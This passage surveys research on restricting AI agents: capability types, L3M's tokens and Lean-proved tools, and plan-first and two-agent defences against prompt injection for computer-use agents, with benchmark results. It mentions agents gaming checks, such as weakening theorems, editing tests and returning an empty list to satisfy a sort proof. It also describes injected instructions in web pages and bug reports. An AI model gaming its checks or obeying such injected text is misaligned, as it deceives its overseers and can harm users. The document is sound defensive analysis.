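A program can use only the capabilities it has been granted and still do the wrong thing. The agent may summarise the wrong contract, or delete a useful file in a folder it has permission to change. Types restrict what the program can access, but the user still depends on the model to use that access well.

Secrets can also leak by routes the types don't describe. For example, a pure function could take longer to run if a contract mentions a merger, and the delay would reveal the merger, as with the question-answering AIs. Odersky and colleagues exclude such covert channels from their guarantee.

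External commands are a larger gap in practice. When a Scala program starts another program, the compiler cannot check what that program does, so the only guarantee left is that the command is on the allow list. If the list includes Python, the agent can again run arbitrary code. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific, safe commands and running them in a sandbox.

The company also has to trust the compiler, the software that runs the compiled code, the library that provides the capabilities, and the model that reads classified text, because the guarantee depends on them. If a library author forgets to declare that a function sends data over the network, the compiler will treat the function as pure. Library authors can also mark a module as safe even though it uses features forbidden to the agent, but they then have to verify it themselves. Researchers have machine-checked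 proofs that the underlying type system is sound, but they don't yet have such proofs for the restricted language as a whole.

### Agents that write their own tools

TACIT checks each program as the agent submits it. An agent that works for weeks might also save a program and reuse it as a new tool. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) presents a system from Amazon that lets agents add tools this way without gaining any new authority (permission to cause effects).

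A person gives the agent a "grant", which might allow it to change files in one folder and contact two websites. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in the grant. These tokens are object capabilities, and the agent needs one for any operation that accesses files, the network or another program.

The agent writes new tools in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. If it often has to collect the unfinished items in a project, it can write a tool that reads every file and returns a list, so the model no longer has to read each file itself. The tool's type declares that it only reads files, so code that tried to contact a website would fail the type check. L3M offers the tool to the agent only if the agent's tokens cover everything the tool declares. When an agent starts other agents, their grants must fit within its own.

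Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker can make the model request any action. The grant limits the resulting damage but doesn't stop secrets from leaking. An agent that may both read a password and publish files can publish the password. TACIT's wrapper is designed to prevent this kind of flow. L3M's developers have designed a way to measure such flows but have not yet built it.

Operators can limit the flow of information themselves by dividing a task between agents. For example, an agent may have to act on bug reports that anyone can submit. Instead of reading a report, it can pass it to a second agent that has no access to the project or the network, and ask whether the report describes a certain fault. A program reduces the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", a fixed list of answers like those in the work on Oracles. The reply can then carry at most log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits,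 from a malicious report to the main agent, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more. The second agent can still answer "no" wrongly.

L3M also provides a rare measurement of what an agent loses when a restriction reduces the effects it can cause. Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. In the two restricted set-ups, the agent had no command line and could take only actions that L3M could undo or whose reach a token had limited in advance.

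| Set-up | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command line, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a command line | 27.0% |
| L3M without a command line or self-written tools | 24.3% |

The difference between Claude Code and L3M with a command line probably reflects the quality of the harness as well as its limits, because nobody had yet tuned L3M. Comparing L3M with and without a command line gives a better estimate of how much restriction reduces performance. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that the restricted agent retained about two thirds of the benefit of a command line. That is true of tasks solved at least once, but the number of successful attempts fell by nearly half, from 34 to 18. TACIT's much smaller loss on software tasks may be partly due to the external commands it still allowed.

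Self-written tools raised the number of solved tasks from 9 to 10 out of 37 (24.3% to 27.0%). This is little evidence that agents benefit from extending themselves, though the developers had not adjusted the prompt to encourage them to do so.

L3M normally has a second model review each call whose effects L3M can neither undo nor limit in advance. When this review covered all command-line calls, the agent used about 85% more model calls, with no clear change in success. The reviewer can approve a bad action, so Eisenach and colleagues treat the review as an extra precaution and rely on the tokens to set the actual limits.

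### Checking proofs

Formal proof is the extreme case of leaving computation open while restricting its results. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. The system searching for a proof can use any method, run for months or even have goals of its own, because a faulty proof fails the check however it was produced. The guarantee is similar to that of a fixed list of answers, except that there are infinitely many valid proofs and nobody has to list them in advance.

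The checker doesn't test whether the theorem states what its author meant. Suppose a designer asks for a function f and a proof that, for every list x, the items of f(x) are in order. A system could define f(x) as the empty list, as the evolved sorting program did, and the checker would correctly accept the proof.

A correct statement must also require f(x) to be a rearrangement of x. With both conditions, a valid proof guarantees that f sorts every list, which no finite set of tests could do for an arbitrary program. Proof removes the risk that a program passes the tests but fails on other inputs, but specification gaming is still possible if the theorem is too weak.

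L3M is working software that has this problem. One of its theorems is that a file tool can't name a path outside the agent's folders. The theorem covers only the text of the path, and a link inside a permitted folder may lead outside the agent's folders, so L3M has to check for links while it runs. Another theorem is that L3M can restore a file after an edit, on the explicit assumption that Git, its storage system, returns the data it saved.

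Trying to prove a statement can reveal that it is false, but not that it is true and too weak. The simplest version of one L3M theorem would have been that no agent's permissions ever exceed those of the first agent in its tree. Eisenach and colleagues found a counterexample, because an agent's children legitimately gain access to their parent's own work, so they proved a more complicated statement instead.

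An agent that can edit the theorem may weaken it to make the proof easier. Eisenach and colleagues point out that L3M will not compile if a change breaks one of its theorems, but will compile if the change also rewrites the theorem. The remedy is similar to the one for coding agents that edited their tests. Someone other than the agent has to control the theorem and check which assumptions the proof uses. Lean lets programmers add axioms, and an agent could prove anything from a false one. L3M therefore rejects agent-written tools whose proofs use "sorry", which marks a proof as unfinished, or any axiom beyond Lean's standard three.

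Even reading a proof can have effects, because a Lean file can contain instructions that run while Lean is still translating the file into a form the kernel can check. If such an instruction deleted a folder, rejecting the proof afterwards would not restore it. L3M therefore inspects the form of each self-written tool before Lean processes it, but its developers have not proved that a malicious file can do no harm during translation.

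People still have to read the theorem and decide whether it states what they want. This is feasible for sorting, where the theorem has two short conditions however long the program and its proof are. A limit on total refunds is also easy to state. But nobody knows how to write the theorem for most of what people ask a general-purpose agent to do, such as writing a fair summary of the changes in a contract.

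## Can restriction work when the agent operates an ordinary computer screen?

Restriction is hardest when the agent operates an ordinary screen, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule can refer to. One approach is to have a model write a complete plan before the agent looks at the screen, so that nothing on a web page can add a step. So far, capable agents have completed fewer tasks under this approach. The plan also limits which steps occur more reliably than it limits what each click does.

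### Clicks without a fixed meaning

A typed tool such as "send_email" always performs the same kind of action, so a designer can forbid it or check inputs like the recipient. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a click at given coordinates, which could log the user in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what the screen shows there.

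An agent can click on any of about two million positions on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. These are easy to list, but no list of permitted positions would make the agent safe, because the same spot may hold a "Cancel" button on one page and a "Pay now" button on the next. Restricting the data type of the agent's output doesn't help either, because safe and unsafe clicks are both pairs of screen coordinates.

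Checking a button's label before each click would help only sometimes, because "Continue" may open another form or complete a purchase. A checker has to interpret the page to know what a click will do, and any model that does this can make mistakes.

The page may also contain reviews, advertisements and other text from people the user has no reason to trust. An ordinary screen agent takes a new screenshot after each action, and the same model reads it and chooses the next action. Every screenshot is therefore another opportunity for prompt injection.

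### A plan written in advance

Foerster and colleagues separate reading the screen from deciding what to do. Their system has three parts:

- The planner is a language model that receives the user's request but never sees the screen. It writes a complete program, with branches for the situations it expects.
- The screen reader is a model that can process images. It answers the program's questions, such as whether a notice is visible or where a button is, but it can't change the program.
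- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program, passes its questions to the screen reader and uses the answers to choose between branches.

This gives the agent control-flow integrity, which guarantees that only the steps in the approved plan can run, in the order and under the conditions the plan sets. An instruction on a web page to email the user's passwords to a stranger may confuse the screen reader, but the interpreter still runs only the planner's program.

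The plan works as an allow list for one task. Nobody can list in advance everything an open-ended agent may need to do, but the planner only has to list what the agent may need to do for the current request.

The design builds on CaMeL, which also writes the whole program first but is meant for agents with typed tools. CaMeL tracks where data came from, so its policies can also block actions such as emailing a confidential document to the wrong person. Foerster and colleagues left such policies out because they only work for tools with a specific meaning, such as one for sending email.

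### Looking up a price

Suppose a user wants to know what a certain kettle costs at an online shop. The planner doesn't know whether a cookie notice will cover the page or where the search box is. Part of its plan, in simplified form, might be:

```
page = describe_screen()
if check(page, "A cookie notice is visible"):
    button = find("a button that accepts cookies")
    click(button)
box = find("the shop's own search box")
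click(box)
type_text("1.7-litre steel kettle")
```

The interpreter works through it as follows:

1. It sends a screenshot to the screen reader, which describes the page in words.
2. It has a model compare this description with the sentence "A cookie notice is visible". The model can answer only that the sentence is true, that it is false or that it can't tell.
3. If there is a notice, the interpreter asks for the coordinates of the button and clicks there. The plans in the study try several descriptions of the button in case one doesn't work.
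4. If there is no notice, the interpreter goes straight to the search box.
5. After the search, the program checks that results have appeared and asks the screen reader for the price. If it finds none, a fallback branch scrolls down and looks again. If that fails too, the program reports failure.

The planner receives no information about whether there was a notice or what the kettle cost. False information on the screen can still affect which approved branch runs.

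A plan made of clicks also guarantees less than one made of typed calls. The program specifies "a button that accepts cookies", but the interpreter receives only coordinates. If the screen reader makes an ordinary mistake, the agent may click on something the planner never intended.

The design doesn't restrict the planner. If the planner misunderstands the request, or satisfies it in a way the user wouldn't want, the interpreter still runs the plan. Foerster and colleagues point out that a person can inspect the plan before it runs, though this takes more work as plans get longer.

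### Plans of 200 lines

Foerster and colleagues measured 886 plans for OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They compared these with 242 CaMeL plans for AgentDojo, whose tasks use typed tools.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | OSWorld, basic instructions | OSWorld, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 20 | 41 |
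| Branches | 4 | 11 | 40 |

About half the steps in an OSWorld plan are fallbacks that go unused in a given run, included because the planner has to prepare for screens it can't see. Only 9% of branches in the OSWorld plans with full instructions depended solely on values inside the plan, such as a counter, compared with 79% in AgentDojo.

The full instructions told the planner to observe, verify and then act, and included routines for common situations such as cookie notices and failed clicks. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, as the screen reader, these instructions raised the number of tasks solved within three attempts from 11 to 35 out of 60. People had therefore anticipated some situations for the planner. They had also developed the method by studying successful plans on OSWorld itself, so it may work less well elsewhere.

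### What the OSWorld scores measure

The study reports its results as pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k independent attempts. The measure assumes that someone can always pick out a successful attempt if there is one. Foerster and colleagues therefore call it an upper bound, and also report results for single attempts. Even with perfect selection, a failed attempt on a user's own computer may already have sent a message or changed a file.

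The researchers first ran three models without protection, with one attempt and at most 15 steps per task. They then used each model as the screen reader in the protected system and tested it on the tasks it had solved without protection.

| Screen reader | Tasks solved without protection | Solved again on the first attempt | Solved again within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
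| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

The study's claim that the system retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models is based on the last row, which compares five attempts by the protected system with one by the frontier model. On its first attempt, the protected system solved only 31 of Claude's 109 tasks.

If each attempt at each task had the same chance p of success, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.284, five attempts would solve about 81% of the tasks. The system actually solved 57%, which suggests that it fails repeatedly on certain tasks, so extra attempts help less than they would if failures were random. With 20 attempts, it solved about 73%.

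These are also the tasks that Claude could finish in 15 steps. Under that limit, Claude scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark, compared with a published score of 58.1% for 50 steps. The 57% is therefore weak evidence about longer tasks.

For small models, the study reports a relative improvement of up to 19%. UI-TARS scored 24.4% alone in one attempt and 29.0% in the protected system in three attempts. The gain depends on the extra attempts, because on the first attempt the protected system solved 51 of the 339 tasks that the benchmark can score automatically, while UI-TARS alone solved 60.

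Three of the study's nine authors work for AI Sequrity Company, which does business in this field, so a test by other researchers is useful. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. The design completed 13.2% of the tasks on average, compared with 55.1% for an unprotected agent. These researchers were promoting a rival design, however, and they used GPT-5 as the planner throughout while the unprotected agent ran on newer models, so the comparison may overstate the loss.

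Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) provide a more even comparison in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. They tested COBRA, a successor to the design, on 361 tasks from a version of OSWorld that also offers typed tools, and gave every system five attempts. UI-TARS, the weaker model, solved 23.5% of the tasks alone and 36.8% with the stronger GPT-5 as its planner. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 51.0% alone but only 38.8% as both planner and screen reader, about a quarter fewer.

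### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

Small interruptions, such as a cookie notice, add few branches to a plan because the program handles each one and then continues with the same next step. Ten possible interruptions need only about ten extra branches. The number grows much faster when each discovery changes what the agent should do next. If each of ten steps could lead to three different continuations, the planner would have to prepare for 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes.

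Some tasks can't be planned without reading untrusted material. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a colleague's to-do list, the planner can't write the steps until something has read the list. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge this as a fundamental limitation.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) argues that plans fixed in advance are less suitable for long tasks. For example, an agent that repairs software has to read code, run it, see what fails and revise its explanation of the bug. The results for COBRA fit this argument. Sonnet 5 alone solved 34 of 93 tasks that involve several applications, compared with 16 under COBRA, although it did better under COBRA on tasks within some single programs.

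Twin Agent instead divides the work between two agents that run side by side. The "Explore Agent" reads untrusted text but can't carry out any privileged action, while the "Safe Agent" acts but never sees that text. Before each action, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the benchmark. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so it only has to supply what is missing. A detector, also a language model, blocks hints that look like attacks.

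Hu and colleagues tested this on 232 software repairs with malicious instructions in the bug reports, and on AgentDojo.

| Benchmark | Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software repairs | Two agents, no hints | 0% | 0% |
| Software repairs | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
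| AgentDojo | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

The results show that short hints can preserve an agent's usefulness on long software tasks. They are weaker evidence against advance planning on such tasks, because the comparison with CaMeL used only AgentDojo and allowed CaMeL fewer planning retries than it normally gets. The agent without hints failed every repair because it never saw the bug report.

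Twin Agent also offers a different kind of protection. A hint of 100 keyboard characters can carry about 657 bits, far more than an answer of "true", "false" or "can't tell". The design relies on the assumption that a message short enough to be a hint can't both evade the detector and mislead the Safe Agent. Of 232 attacks tailored to the design, 11 succeeded. Hu and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee. The system costs about twice as much to run as an undefended agent.

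The Safe Agent was not tested on ordinary computer screens, where restriction may be harder to apply. In the software tasks, it could read the code and see the results of its commands, and only the bug report was off limits. On many web pages, though, trusted buttons and untrusted text appear side by side, which could make it harder to block one without the other.

### A new program for each action

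Secure-CUA, the rival design that Choudhary and colleagues tested on WebArena, uses software to put labelled placeholders over the parts of the page that outsiders can write in. The planner sees the rest of the screen and writes a short program for the next action only, so it can adapt as the page changes.

In one example, a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The program requests the review as text and allows that text to go only into the Description field. The planner never reads the review, and another model locates the field on the covered screen before the software inserts the text, so nothing in the review can change where it goes.

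Secure-CUA completed 53.6% of the WebArena tasks, close to the unprotected agent's 55.1%. The differences were larger for individual models. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better with Secure-CUA on all four websites, by 20.4 percentage points on one, so the other two models must have lost more than five points on average. Tasks also took about three times as long with Secure-CUA. Still, the overall result suggests that much of the earlier loss came from planning without any view of the screen.

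The experiment contained no attacks, so the case for Secure-CUA's security rests on its design. That design assumes the software can identify which parts of a page to cover. Choudhary and colleagues wrote rules for this by hand and trusted everything that came from the site's own developer. A general-purpose agent will visit many sites that nobody has written rules for, although the researchers suggest that software could write them.

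### Checking what a click causes

A designer can also restrict a click's effect instead of the click itself. On a website, a click that approves a loan makes the browser send a request, which usually identifies the operation even though the click doesn't. COBRA keeps the advance plan and also checks these requests before they leave the computer. If it has a description of the site's operations, it can let the agent post a comment but stop it from approving a loan, much as it could if the site offered typed tools.

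Without such a description, COBRA can only limit which sites the agent contacts. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA with and without descriptions on 19 forbidden requests, using a benchmark that uses GitLab and Reddit. Without descriptions, the list of permitted sites blocked all five requests to other sites but none of the 14 forbidden operations on permitted sites. With descriptions, COBRA blocked all 19 requests. Websites rarely publish such descriptions. A program can draft them, but people still have to review the drafts. In two tests, the drafts covered every necessary operation for 18 of 25 tasks and 18 of 26 tasks.

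Some effects never appear in a web request. An email program may send messages by another route, and a desktop program can change files directly. A web request may also lack the information needed to apply a restriction. If a shop's checkout sends only item numbers, COBRA can't enforce a spending limit, because the total appears only on the screen.

An agent that can also use a command line may reach the same result without clicking. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore ties permission to the protected effect, whether the agent causes it through the screen, a command or a function call. Designers still have to identify and register the routes to each effect.

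### Permissions that change during a task

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer-security researchers, points out that nobody does this for an agent. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and new subtasks emerge as the agent works. The paper asks how the agent's permissions should change during the task.

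Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel and book a room if it costs less than $150. During the search, the agent has to read many pages but doesn't need to pay anyone. To book the room, it has to make one payment to one hotel. If it had every permission from the start, it could also pay during the search.

COBRA can handle this by attaching permissions to branches of the plan. The permission to pay would exist only in the booking branch and expire when that branch ended. This works only if the planner foresaw the branch. If the hotel takes bookings only through another company's website, the agent needs a permission that the plan doesn't include.

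As with Progent's rules, a person could approve the extra permission, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that people may approve requests they don't understand. A second model could decide instead, but attackers may mislead it too, and nobody can prove that it will apply the intended policy. The paper proposes software that translates the user's words into formal rules and checks that the rules match the words. It considers this an unsolved problem, partly because the meaning of words such as "sensitive" depends on context.

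COBRA asks the user for missing information only before the plan starts, so that nothing on a web page can prompt a new question. If the agent discovers halfway through a booking that it needs another website, it can't get permission to use it under that plan.
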